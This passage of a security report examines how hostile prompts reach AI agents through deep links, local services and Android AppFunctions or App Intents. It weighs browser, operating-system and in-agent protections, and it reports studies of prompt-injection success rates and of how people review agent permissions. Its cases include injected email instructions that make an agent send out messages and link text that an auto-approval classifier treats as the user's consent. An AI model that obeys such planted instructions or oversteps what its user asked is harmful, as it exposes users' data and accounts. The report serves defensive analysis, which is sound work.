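
AutoGen Studio tried to keep websites out by accepting connections only from pages on the same computer. In Microsoft's test, a page loaded by the agent's browser still connected. Microsoft says this is because anything that browser loads counts as local. That is hard to reconcile with how browsers normally work, since they report which website a page came from, whether a person or an agent is operating them.

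Claude Code's editor extension and OpenClaw had also exposed local services to web pages, but the user had to visit the page. An agent that does research may open many pages its user never sees. Microsoft suggested that an attacker could steer such an agent to a malicious page with a comment on a legitimate news site. Microsoft's filter for prompt injection might catch that comment, but it does not stop the malicious page's code from running once the agent opens the page.

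The flaw put few people at risk because the vulnerable service never appeared in a published AutoGen Studio package. It affected only developers who had built the program from its latest source code during a limited period. The maintainers changed the service to require the normal login and to stop taking the command from the connection address.

Microsoft described the agent as a confused deputy and advised developers to require a login for local services, even those that only programs on the same computer can reach. It also recommended allowing only approved programs to start as MCP servers, and having the agent browse from a separate user account, container or virtual machine.

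### Functions in place of links

Google and Apple now offer assistants a more structured way to use apps. A developer lists the actions an assistant may take, each with a name, a description and a set of inputs. Each input has a type, such as text or a date. The assistant calls an action directly instead of writing a link.

On Android, these actions are called AppFunctions. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* compares them to the tools of an MCP server that runs on the phone. The photo application could declare a function that takes a title and a date and creates an album. Android would add the function to an index, where Gemini could find it and fill in the title and date from the user's request.

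Apple's version is called App Intents. A developer can base an action on one of Apple's schemas, which are templates for common tasks such as deleting photos. According to Apple's developer talk *Secure your app* (2026), the action then becomes a tool for Siri, and Siri's model chooses when to call it and with which inputs.

An assistant that calls a function in a particular app avoids several problems with links. Another app cannot intercept the call by claiming the same scheme. The inputs arrive as separate values, so there is no link to decode or split. A web page also cannot call the function directly. An Android app can call its own functions, but to call those of other apps it needs a permission that Android grants only to authorized system assistants.

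Google limits access further during testing. Developers have to join a preview program to connect their functions to Gemini, and until their connected app is published, only testers they have listed can use it.

### When the assistant has to ask

Version 37.2 of Android's programming interface adds controls that let users decide which assistants can use which apps, according to Google's *AppFunctionManager*. To keep older software working, Android grants "always allow" access by default where developers have not adopted the new controls. Users can restrict or block this access in the settings, and Google plans to end this default in a future release.

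If an assistant needs permission, one approval can cover a whole task. Google's *AppInteractionSession* gives the example of an assistant that uses the same app twice in a conversation and asks for permission only once. The session closes automatically after a time limit. Google's *AppInteractionManager* provides settings screens where users can review each assistant's access.

Permission to use an app is separate from approval of a particular action. According to InfoQ (2026), Google has said that users must confirm sensitive actions such as purchases, and can watch the assistant work and take over from it.

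Apple's system decides whether to ask the user for confirmation based on the action's risk rating and the current situation, such as whether the assistant has been reading outside content. Schemas for deleting data, sharing it or changing something that other people use have higher risk ratings. If the user declines, the action does not run. Developers can also add their own confirmation request with `requestConfirmation()`.

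People can use Siri on a locked phone, so Apple lets developers require the user to unlock it before an action runs. Under Apple's *authenticationPolicy*, a developer's own actions run without unlocking by default. For actions that use Apple's schemas, Apple sets the default based on how sensitive each schema is, and developers can only make that default stricter.

The three approaches compare as follows:

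| | Deep links | AppFunctions | App Intents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer declares | A URL scheme or web address | Named functions and their inputs | Named actions and their inputs |
| Who can start an action | Anyone who gets a person or program to open a link | The app itself and authorized assistants | Siri and other system features |
| When the user is asked | Depends on the browser and the receiving app | When an assistant needs access, and before sensitive actions | When the system considers the risk high, or the developer requires it |

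### What typed functions leave unsolved

Android's permission check identifies the assistant making a call, but not who wrote the text that led to it. In one of Google's examples, a user asks an assistant to find a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. An authorized assistant makes both calls, but Lisa wrote the email. If she had also included an instruction to send her the user's other messages, an assistant able to do so might follow it.

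Input types do not prevent this, because a message or a shopping item can contain almost any text. Apple warned that an injected instruction could change which action Siri chooses, or change only an input to that action, such as the recipient of a message. It called preventing such attacks "an active research area" and advised developers to limit the damage.

Even an action that seems harmless, such as setting a timer, can carry malicious text into a later conversation. In Apple's example, an injected instruction makes Siri create a timer with malicious text as its label. When the user later asks for a list of timers, Siri reads the label, and the text enters a new conversation. Apple's system therefore sometimes asks for confirmation before setting a timer.

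Asking for permission only once per task makes an assistant less tiresome to use, but it could help an attacker. If the user has approved access to the email app to find the recipe, a malicious instruction in the email containing it might trigger a second call without the assistant asking again. The user would then depend on the assistant treating the second call as sensitive.

The receiving app can do little about this itself. Starting with the Android version code-named Cinnamon Bun, Android no longer tells the app which assistant called its function, according to Google's *android.app.appfunctions*. The app therefore has to act on a request without knowing where it came from, as it does with a link. Google recommends that functions behave the same for every caller.

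An assistant is also not limited to the functions an app lists. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* describes an upcoming feature called Computer Control, which lets an assistant preinstalled by the phone's maker operate an app through its ordinary screens, without the developer having to change the app. Even if the photo application's developer left deletion out of its functions as a precaution, the assistant might still be able to press the delete button.

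## Operating system and browser protections applied to agents

Browsers and operating systems had protections against malicious links long before AI agents existed. Most of these protections control whether a link can start an application, or which application it starts. They work the same way when the application is an agent, but they do almost nothing to check the text in the link, which the agent acts on.

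### What Chrome checks before it asks

When a web page opens a link with a custom scheme, the browser is the first program that can stop it. Chromium's *external protocol handler*, part of the open-source code behind Chrome, makes these checks on desktop computers:

1. If the user has done nothing in the browser since the last link of this kind, Chrome blocks the new one.
2. If the scheme is on a fixed list, Chrome blocks the link. The list includes `file`, `javascript` and `res`, the scheme that once let web pages work out which software a visitor had installed.
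3. If the scheme is `mailto`, Chrome opens the link without asking.
4. If an administrator or the user has already approved the scheme for the requesting site, Chrome opens the link without asking.
5. Otherwise, Chrome shows a confirmation dialog.

No agent's scheme is on the list, so a first link to an agent normally reaches the last step.

Eric Lawrence, a Microsoft product manager who has worked on the Edge browser, writes in *Web to app communication app protocols* (2019, updated June 2026) that since version 64, Chrome has encoded spaces and quotation marks in a link before passing it on. This keeps a web page from adding command-line options the way attackers did with Trillian and Electron. It does not help if the handler decodes the link and then misuses the result, as Positive Security found with Microsoft's LocalBridge and Joernchen found with Claude Code.

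Chromium also limits these links to 2,048 characters. This blocks the longest prompts that Cursor and Claude Desktop accept, but still allows a couple of hundred words.

### What the dialog leaves out

Internet Explorer's old dialog showed the whole link, the name of the program and a warning that opening the link could harm the computer. Chrome, Edge and Firefox now show much less. Chrome names the requesting site. According to Mozilla's *permissionDialog.js*, Firefox 145 names the site only if the address bar does not already show it, for example when the request comes from another site's frame inside the page. The dialogs normally name the application too, but Edge takes that name from the program's own file.

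Lawrence objects that people can no longer tell they are making a security decision. Browser designers answer that most users could not judge a link even with all the details. That argument is strong for links full of command-line options but weaker for plain-language prompts, which many people could judge if they saw them. However, the browser can't easily show the prompt, because each application decides which part of its links holds it. A link that opens a project folder therefore produces the same dialog as one that asks for the user's private files.

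Firefox makes one exception, for digital identity wallets. If the scheme belongs to a wallet, the dialog warns that the site may be requesting a real identity document. Mozilla could add a similar warning for agents, but the code for Firefox 145 has none.

### "Always allow"

Repeated prompts annoy people who open the same application every day, so browsers offer to remember the user's answer. Chrome and Firefox used to remember it for the whole scheme, so any website could then open the application without a prompt. Chrome and Edge removed the option in version 77 because users had no obvious way to review or undo their choice. Lawrence's *Bypassing appprotocol prompts* (2020) reports that users and IT departments complained because even the real Microsoft Teams website now triggered the prompt every time.

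The option returned in version 84 of both browsers, limited to one scheme on one site. Firefox 84 made the same change. Safari 17 added an "Always Allow" button, also limited to one site, according to the blog post *Always Allow Safari Bookmarklets*, which found no setting for undoing the choice.

Under the narrower option, someone who always allows `cursor` links from Cursor's website does not also allow them from other sites. But the approval covers every such link that the approved site opens, whoever supplied it. In the discussion under Leitschuh's bug report *'Always allow' for external protocol / scheme handling should be a per-origin permission*, a Mozilla engineer pointed out that this would not fully solve the Zoom problem. Zoom's website forwards visitors to a `zoommtg` link, so an attacker could send people to Zoom's real site with a meeting number the attacker chose.

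Mozilla's engineers and Leitschuh disagreed about how many people were at risk, though neither side gave a number. One engineer expected few, because people tend to ignore checkboxes in dialogs. Leitschuh replied that startled Windows users were still joining his test call.

For an agent, the approved site might be a company wiki or ticket system, since agent makers suggest putting links there. Anyone who can add a link to the site could then open the agent on a colleague's computer without the browser's confirmation prompt. Approving the site saves one click per link, which doesn't justify the risk for a program with terminal access.

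### What a click proves

Chrome's first check requires a user gesture, such as a click. It mainly prevents a page from opening one application after another. Chrome keeps a single value for the whole browser that records whether a launch is allowed. It starts as yes, changes to no after each launch, and returns to yes at the user's next action. The first link after the browser starts therefore needs no click, and a click on one page can allow a different page to launch an application. Lawrence acknowledges that the check blocks some legitimate links and lets through some it should stop. A single launch is enough to deliver a malicious prompt, so the check offers little protection against one.

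Other browsers have similar rules. An extension developer complained to Mozilla that Firefox had blocked a legitimate launch because it did not recognize the user's action. An app developer suspected, in *SFSafariViewController will sometimes ignore redirects to non-https URLs if no user interaction*, that Safari's in-app browser dropped a redirect because too much time had passed since the user last touched the page. A patch for WebKit (2021), Safari's engine, makes it ignore custom-scheme links from sandboxed frames. One reviewer worried that the patch might affect ads that open the App Store.

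Even a perfect record of clicks would not show what the user wanted. A Mozilla engineer told Leitschuh that a browser cannot distinguish a click on the invitation to a meeting someone has attended for 40 weeks from a click in a phishing email. The engineers also feared that stricter rules would drive developers to riskier designs, such as Zoom's hidden web server.

Their preferred remedy was a second confirmation in the receiving application. Browsers can open `mailto` links freely because mail programs open a draft and don't send it. An agent that pre-fills a prompt and waits follows the same principle. If the agent auto-submits the prompt, the user's only chance to refuse is the browser's vague question.

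### Links that skip the browser's question

The dialog appears only when a browser opens another application, so it does not cover links to web assistants or to OpenClaw's control page.

Links in other programs get uneven treatment:

- Microsoft Office asks in terms that make the security decision clear, according to Lawrence, although Follina showed that a document could start a handler without a click.
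- Chromium's PDF viewer ignores every application link except `mailto`.
- Adobe's Acrobat Reader shows a warning, but with its Protected Mode on it does not open the application even if the user agrees.
- Firefox always asks when another program hands it a custom link, according to a reply on Mozilla's bug tracker to a user of the mail program Lotus Notes.

Many programs, including agents, can open links without asking for approval, so an agent's developer cannot assume that anyone approved a link before the agent received it.

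### Sender identity stops at the browser

Chrome's dialog displays the site that requested a link, and Chrome uses that site to look up earlier approvals. But Chrome passes on only the link, and the operating systems add little or no reliable information about the sender.

Lawrence suggests that operating systems should tell the handler how a link reached it. He also suggests that an application registering a scheme should list the websites that may use it. Some ActiveX controls, the old plug-ins for Internet Explorer, had such a restriction.

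This would help most with install links. If Cursor knew which site a link came from, it could refuse links from unfamiliar sites or describe them differently from those in its own directory of servers. Prompt links would still be hard to judge, because useful ones come from wikis, tickets and dashboards where many people write, and the site's name does not identify the author.

Web assistants already have more information about where a link came from, because browsers usually tell a website which page a visitor came from. A Mozilla engineer suggested that Zoom's site use this information to detect visitors forwarded by an attacker. An assistant could likewise refuse to auto-submit prompts from other sites. The linking page can withhold this information, so the assistant would have to treat visitors of unknown origin as if they came from another site.

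### Verified links and PKCE reach a different problem

Verified links determine which app receives a link, and PKCE makes an intercepted sign-in code useless. Agents need both protections because Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor use custom schemes, which other programs can also claim, and a stolen sign-in could expose whatever account the user was connecting to the agent.

Neither protects the user from a hostile link that reaches the right agent. In PromptFiction, the link opened Claude Desktop, the intended receiver, but carried a hostile prompt. Attackers could exploit TikTok's flaw through a verified link. Verified links can also open an app without the user's confirmation, so a developer who replaces a custom scheme with a verified link may have to add a confirmation step inside the agent.

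PKCE protects a single exchange during sign-in. It would not have stopped OpenCode's sign-in flaw, the header attack on VS Code or the theft of OpenClaw's token, because none of them relied on an intercepted sign-in code.

### Websites that remove custom links

Some websites keep only `http` and `https` links. According to Anthropic, GitHub removes Claude Code's deep links from project descriptions, issues, proposed code changes and wikis, leaving the label as plain text. A stranger therefore cannot hide such a link behind a harmless-looking label in a GitHub issue.

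Anthropic's workaround is to print the whole link as code for the reader to copy into the browser's address bar. Copying takes more effort than clicking and lets the reader see the link, although the encoding makes a long prompt hard to read. A pasted link has no requesting site, so Chromium browsers offer no "always allow" option for it.

GitHub's rule does not affect prompt links to web assistants, because they use `https`. A web link can also lead to a page that opens the custom link, as Proofpoint's web link did to get around the same restriction in Outlook. The browser should then ask the user before starting the agent, so removing the custom link adds a step for the attacker and gives the user another chance to stop.

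### What administrators can block

An organization that doesn't need an agent's links can block them in Chrome and Edge with a policy called URLBlocklist. A blocked link leads to an error page. Lawrence's *Defense Techniques* (2023) gives the example of `ms-appinstaller`, which opens Microsoft's App Installer. Many organizations wanted to disable that handler after someone found a security flaw in it in 2022. An administrator can also block every scheme and permit only the ones employees need.

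According to Google's *URL blocklist filter format*, the policy can block a custom scheme only as a whole. A company therefore cannot block Cursor's install links while allowing its prompt links. Claude Code's VS Code extension uses the editor's own scheme, so blocking that scheme also disables links to every other extension.

Ordinary web links allow more precision because the filter can match the path and the query. For the made-up web assistant from earlier, this entry would block prompt links without blocking the assistant:

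`assistant.example/new?prompt=*`

It would also stop useful prompt links, and the administrator would have to know which parameter the assistant reads.

These are browser settings, and Google's *Allow or block access to websites* warns that other apps may not respect them. A blocked link could still open from a mail program. On Windows 11, Lawrence found no simple way to block an arbitrary scheme everywhere without uninstalling the application that handles it. Windows settings only let users switch to another app that supports the scheme. Lawrence got around this with a small program that registered for the scheme and only displayed the link.

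A switch in the application itself, like the one Microsoft later added to App Installer, is more thorough. Claude Code has a setting, `disableDeepLinkRegistration`, that stops it from registering its scheme, and an organization can enforce the setting so that users cannot reverse it. Without the setting, a registration that an administrator deleted by hand might come back, because Claude Code registers the scheme when someone uses the program. The setting covers only the terminal version, since Claude Desktop and the VS Code extension have their own handlers.

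Browser makers can also block a scheme for everyone. Since version 96, Edge has downloaded a list of links to allow or block automatically, and Microsoft can update the list within hours. Lawrence expects Microsoft to block a scheme this way only if attackers are exploiting it widely, and researchers found most of the agent flaws before any known attack. His proposal to include version numbers would suit agents well, because Edge could then block links to an outdated copy of Claude Code and still allow links to updated ones.

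Administrators can weaken the protections too. Microsoft's *AutoLaunchProtocolsFromOrigins* describes a policy that skips the browser's confirmation prompt for chosen schemes and sites. One of its examples lets any website open Outlook. The policy cannot single out a page within a site, so approving a wiki approves every page on it. Mozilla's *AutoLaunchProtocolsFromOrigins* requires administrators to name each site. Microsoft's *Show an "Always open" checkbox in external protocol dialog* describes a separate policy that lets administrators hide that checkbox from users.

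### Sandboxes limit the damage

All the protections described so far act before the agent receives the link. A sandbox limits what the agent can access afterward, regardless of whether the harm comes from a prompt, a misparsed option or a malicious MCP server.

A deep link normally opens its handler outside the browser's sandbox. The handler has the user's access to files, and if the user started the browser as an administrator on Windows, it also gets administrator rights. A coding agent opened from a browser running as administrator would have far more power than its user probably intended.

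Running an agent in its own sandbox limits the files and programs it can use. Mozilla's *Native messaging for a strictly-confined Firefox* explains that Firefox, when packaged as a Snap or Flatpak on Linux, can see only a small part of the computer's files and cannot start the helper programs that some extensions need. Mozilla describes a go-between that prompts the user before starting one. A coding agent depends on other programs even more than Firefox does, since it has to run compilers and tests, and each exception that makes it more useful also weakens the sandbox.

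The earlier attacks suggest that a sandbox helps only if it controls network connections as well as files and the agent cannot turn it off. In Claudy Day, the data left through a server that the sandbox permitted. OpenClaw's container failed because anyone with the stolen token could disable it.

Windows also limits which links a sandboxed app can open. According to Lawrence, the app can open links that use a built-in Windows scheme only if the scheme's registration marks it as safe. This would help with an agent that opens links itself, since an injected instruction could reach fewer handlers. A sandbox does little to protect connected accounts, though, because an agent that can see only one folder can still send email if the user has given it access to a mailbox.

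### The protections compared

In this table, a place to open is a folder, project or conversation. A tool configuration adds an MCP server or a plugin. A connection is a server the agent will contact or a sign-in to an outside account. The ratings assume that a stranger wrote the link.

| Protection | Place to open | Prompt | Tool configuration | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser's question | Limits: the user can refuse, but does not see the place | Limits: the user can refuse, but does not see the text; web assistants skip the question | Limits: the user can refuse, but does not see the command | Limits: covers installed apps, but not web pages like OpenClaw's |
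| User gesture | Limits: stops a page from opening window after window | Does not help: one launch is enough | Does not help: one launch is enough | Does not help: one launch is enough |
| Verified links | Does not help: anyone can write a link to the right app | Does not help: the right agent receives the hostile text | Does not help: the check covers the app, not the tool | Limits: keeps sign-in codes from other apps, but lets a hostile address through |
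| PKCE | Does not help: no sign-in code is involved | Does not help: it does not examine text | Does not help: it does not examine commands | Limits: makes a stolen code useless, but not a stolen token |
| Sender identity | Does not help: it rarely reveals the website | Does not help: it does not reveal who wrote the text | Limits: an iOS app can accept these only from its maker's other apps; Windows gives no sender | Limits: same as for tools |
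| Removing custom links | Limits: the user has to copy the link | Limits: leaves links to web assistants | Limits: a web page can still open the install link | Limits: leaves web links such as OpenClaw's |
| Blocking in the browser | Limits: other programs can still open the link | Limits: can also cover web assistants, but not other programs | Limits: blocks the whole scheme, but only in the browser | Limits: other programs can still open the link |
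| No registered handler | Prevents: no application receives the custom link | Prevents, for custom schemes: web assistants need no handler | Prevents: no application receives the install link | Prevents, for custom schemes: OpenClaw's web link would still work |
| Sandbox around the agent | Limits: the agent can open only permitted folders | Limits: fewer files are within reach, but connected accounts remain | Limits: restricts the new program if it runs inside the sandbox | Limits: can block unknown servers, but not a token sent from the user's browser |

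## Protections inside the agent

Unlike a browser, the agent's software can identify which part of a link holds the prompt. It can parse the link, reject unexpected parts, show the user the rest and limit what the new session may do. Claude Code takes most of these steps, as Anthropic documents in *Launch sessions from links*.

### A short list of permitted contents

A link to the terminal version of Claude Code can only open a session, because its handler accepts no other action. Anthropic lists three parameters:

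| Parameter | What it holds | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| `q` | A prompt | At most 5,000 characters |
| `cwd` | The full path of a folder to open | No network locations, no "..", and no characters that are invisible or reverse the direction of text |
| `repo` | The name of a GitHub repository | Opens only a copy in which the user has already run Claude Code |

Earlier flaws show why such limits help. A network location can make Windows contact a stranger's server, and VLC's playlists could still do this after their fix. Putting ".." in a web address let attackers choose where Word saved a shortcut. The `repo` parameter is the strictest because a link's author can only pick from projects the user already has. If no copy matches, Claude Code opens in the user's home folder, which usually holds more personal files than a single project. The session's header shows the chosen folder.

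The list of permitted parameters has no field for a command, a setting or an MCP server, so these links cannot install a tool the way Cursor's can. But such a list protects the user only if the whole program treats the parameters' contents as plain data. Joernchen's attack hid a setting inside the prompt, which is a permitted parameter. Anthropic introduced the 5,000-character limit and a warning about long prompts in version 2.1.85, but the flaw remained until version 2.1.118.

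Even when the parser works perfectly, it leaves the meaning of the prompt to the user.

### Waiting for Enter

Claude Code next puts the prompt in the input box and waits for the user to submit it, as Claude Desktop has done since Anthropic fixed PromptFiction. If pre-fill works as intended, clicking a link is no longer enough to send a stranger's request to the model.

The line that marks the prompt as external stays below the box until the user sends or clears the text. For prompts over 1,000 characters, it also includes advice to scroll through the whole text, but Anthropic does not describe anything that forces the user to do so before pressing Enter.

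A line like this is easy to overlook. *On the Feasibility of Fine-Grained TLS Security Configurations in Web Browsers* (2018) summarizes earlier browser research, which found that users tend to ignore passive signs such as the padlock. Warnings that interrupt people and require a response work better, but they lose their effect after too many false alarms.

Ordinary notifications can weaken security warnings too. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments, two in the field and one with brain imaging, in which people who had grown used to notifications also paid less attention to warnings. The effect was smaller when the warnings looked different from the notifications or required a different kind of response. In Claude Code, users press Enter to send their own messages and also to send a prompt that a stranger put in a link. Requiring a separate confirmation for prompts from links would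 make them harder to approve by habit.

### A stranger's prompt becomes the user's message

The line below the box informs the user, but Anthropic describes no similar label for the model. This matters more now that Claude Code's default settings have changed. Anthropic states that a session opened by a link follows the usual permission rules. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its individual and team plans have started in Auto mode since August 14, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. Under the usual rules, many people therefore now get an automated check instead of a series of questions.

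Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers of protection. The first scans what the agent's tools return, such as files and web pages, for hidden instructions. The second is a classifier, a model that reviews risky actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results, where hostile text usually enters. Anthropic also leaves out the agent's explanations so that they cannot bias the classifier toward approving an action.

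Neither layer is designed for a prompt that arrives in a link. The first does not scan the prompt because it did not come from a tool. The second treats the user's messages as evidence of what the user has authorized, and the link's text becomes a user message once the user presses Enter. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the classifier had allowed, it found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but had wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent. In a session opened by a link, the link's creator may have written the text that the classifier treats as consent.

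Anthropic designed the Auto mode classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do this has to leave Auto mode or run the command themselves. But the agent can read files and edit the project without going through the classifier, and Anthropic relies on the user to review those edits afterward.

An application could partly close this gap by telling the classifier which words came from a link. The classifier could then require the user to confirm those words before treating them as permission.

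### Showing effects as well as commands

An agent should show the full configuration before a link installs a tool, because dialogs in Cursor and VS Code misled users by leaving parts of it out. Even when an approval request during a session shows a command in full, the user may not be able to tell what it will do.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the agent's request for approval gave too little information. Some reports were in both groups. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the user is approving whatever code the script contains.

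Researchers have proposed making approval requests more informative. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend making clear whether an action can be undone, and separating what the agent is allowed to do from what the user meant it to do. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired of being asked. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a screen that connects each request to the agent's earlier actions. This could help when each step is harmless but the combination is not, such as reading a private document and then sending an email.

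### Fewer permissions for sessions opened by links

Claude Code gives a session opened by a link the same permissions as any other. GitHub's Copilot app even lets the link set the session's mode if the user confirms. A more cautious agent could start these sessions with connected accounts switched off and ask before every command. It would need to record only that the prompt came from a link, not who wrote the link.

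*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) proposes a system that tracks whether outside text influenced an action and, if so, can send even a normally permitted action to a person for review. In a simulation, this reduced the success rate of one class of attacks from 23.1% to 8.7% and required about 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task. These figures depend on assumptions about how well the tracking works and how well people review, so they don't measure performance in real use.

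Tighter permissions would also slow down agents opened from legitimate links. For example, an engineer who opens an agent from an alert during an outage wants it to start investigating immediately. One compromise would be to let the agent read the project freely but require approval before it changes anything or contacts an outside service.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps between research and products. For prompt and install links, the main protections stand as follows:

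| Protection | Status | What the user still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Short list of parameters | In Claude Code | Whether the prompt is safe |
| Pre-fill | In Claude Code and Claude Desktop | Whether to send the prompt |
| Label for outside text | In Claude Code, for the user | Who wrote the prompt and why |
| Complete display of a configuration | Partly in VS Code, which still hides some fields | Whether the tool is trustworthy |
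| Approval of risky actions | In Claude Code, mostly automated by default | Every edit and most commands in Manual mode, far fewer in Auto mode |
| Fewer permissions after a link | Not in Claude Code; related proposals exist | Whether to grant more access |

### How well people review

Most of these protections still rely on the user to notice a problem. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured how people's ability to notice problems changes with practice. For three weeks, participants chose apps from an experimental store that listed the permissions each app requested. The researchers told them to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos, and warned that they could lose course credit if they accepted too many of these apps.

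The analysis covered 102 people, who saw an average of just under five permission screens per weekday. Among those who always saw the same design, the share of dangerous apps rejected fell from 87% to 55%. Among those whose screens changed in appearance, it fell only to 76%. People also became more careful again after a day without warnings. Unlike someone reading a prompt from a link, these participants knew exactly which permissions to look for.

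Asking users to approve an agent's actions can be a weak protection. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

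Anthropic used this result to justify making Auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own computers. But the difference is very large, and the decline over a session fits the earlier research on warnings.

Knowing about the danger does not seem to make developers more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. It found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The share was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43% among those who did not. This difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey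 relied on self-reports and did not use a representative sample.

### What review still achieves

People catch unwanted actions more often in some conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven.

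Nearly all of Yan's participants allowed one unrequested action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome. They refused about two-thirds of the others, which included reading private messages and buying a lounge pass. Yan described each action in plain language and asked for only 18 decisions, while Anthropic's testers judged commands in the middle of other work. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but a prompt in a link is closer to Yan's descriptions than to a terminal command.

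A protection that asks the user for approval is limited by how well the user judges each request. Yan's other two groups had help, but it did not improve their results. In one, a model handled routine actions and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants blocked only 53.9% of them. In the other, participants set rules in advance for categories such as spending and deletion. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of what the assistant asked about, so the group blocked only about 40%.

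None of these experiments tested how carefully people read a prompt from a link. People may read one more carefully than an ordinary permission request, because most people see such prompts less often and each describes a whole task instead of one step. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the 3% rate doesn't prove carelessness, but the 39% rate shows that people sometimes stop an agent when they can see what it intends to do.

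Requiring the user to press Enter is worth keeping even if most users press it too quickly, because auto-submit gives even the most careful user no chance to refuse. In an attack on a whole company, one employee who reads the prompt and reports it could also protect colleagues.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the automated review classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic concluded that the classifier should not replace careful human review of important systems.

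### How often models resist prompt injection

If users and classifiers miss a malicious instruction, the model may still refuse it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition that tested this. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models by placing text in something the agent would read, such as an email, a file or a web page. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took a specific harmful action and did not reveal this to the user in its final answer.

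The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts, and every model failed at least some of the time. The rates varied widely:

| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

An attacker who keeps trying has a good chance of succeeding even if each attempt has a low success rate. Participants successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks that worked on Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. A model's general ability was a poor guide to its resistance. For example, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores on a difficult science test but differed in how well they resisted attacks.

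Attackers in the competition could see the conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. They would rarely have these advantages in practice, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

Newer models resist attacks better. When the researchers replayed successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested later models for Anthropic, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Auto mode. Without Auto mode's safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attacks succeeded with Codex's automated review and 19.03% with full access.

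Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models it tested. Participants in the competition could change their approach after every failure, so the result of zero is not directly comparable with the competition's rates. OpenAI released a new version of its automated review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Both tests placed the hostile text in material that the agent read while working on the user's request. A prompt link instead delivers the text as the request itself, so neither test measures how well models resist hostile links.

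### Why a better model cannot settle the question

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that no fixed policy can stop every attack without blocking some legitimate requests. For example, an agent might receive an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of the department has approved it. The agent should process the refund if the approval is real and refuse if a thief invented it, but the email can be identical in both cases.

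If the agent has no way to check the claim, it has to treat the two emails alike. If it pays with probability *p*, the thief succeeds with probability *p* and the honest employee is refused with probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, so making one kind of error rarer makes the other more common. A more intelligent model has the same problem, because the information it needs is missing.

Their experiments suggest that false claims of this kind are effective. A model acting as the attacker wrote and revised emails to get an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send a message its user had not authorized. It succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common method was to invent an earlier message from the user. On a separate set of emails, two commercial-style injection detectors from Meta did barely better than chance, or worse, at identifying false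 claims of authority.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the argument applies only when the agent cannot tell the two situations apart, and that they do not prove such cases must exist for every agent. An agent could request cryptographic proof of the sender's identity, check the company's records or ask the user. Each method can verify only some claims, but that may be enough for a narrow task.

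The application can distinguish a prompt that the user typed from one that arrived in a link, provided it keeps that information after the user presses Enter. It usually cannot tell whether the link came from a colleague or a stranger, but the user sometimes can because they remember where they clicked.
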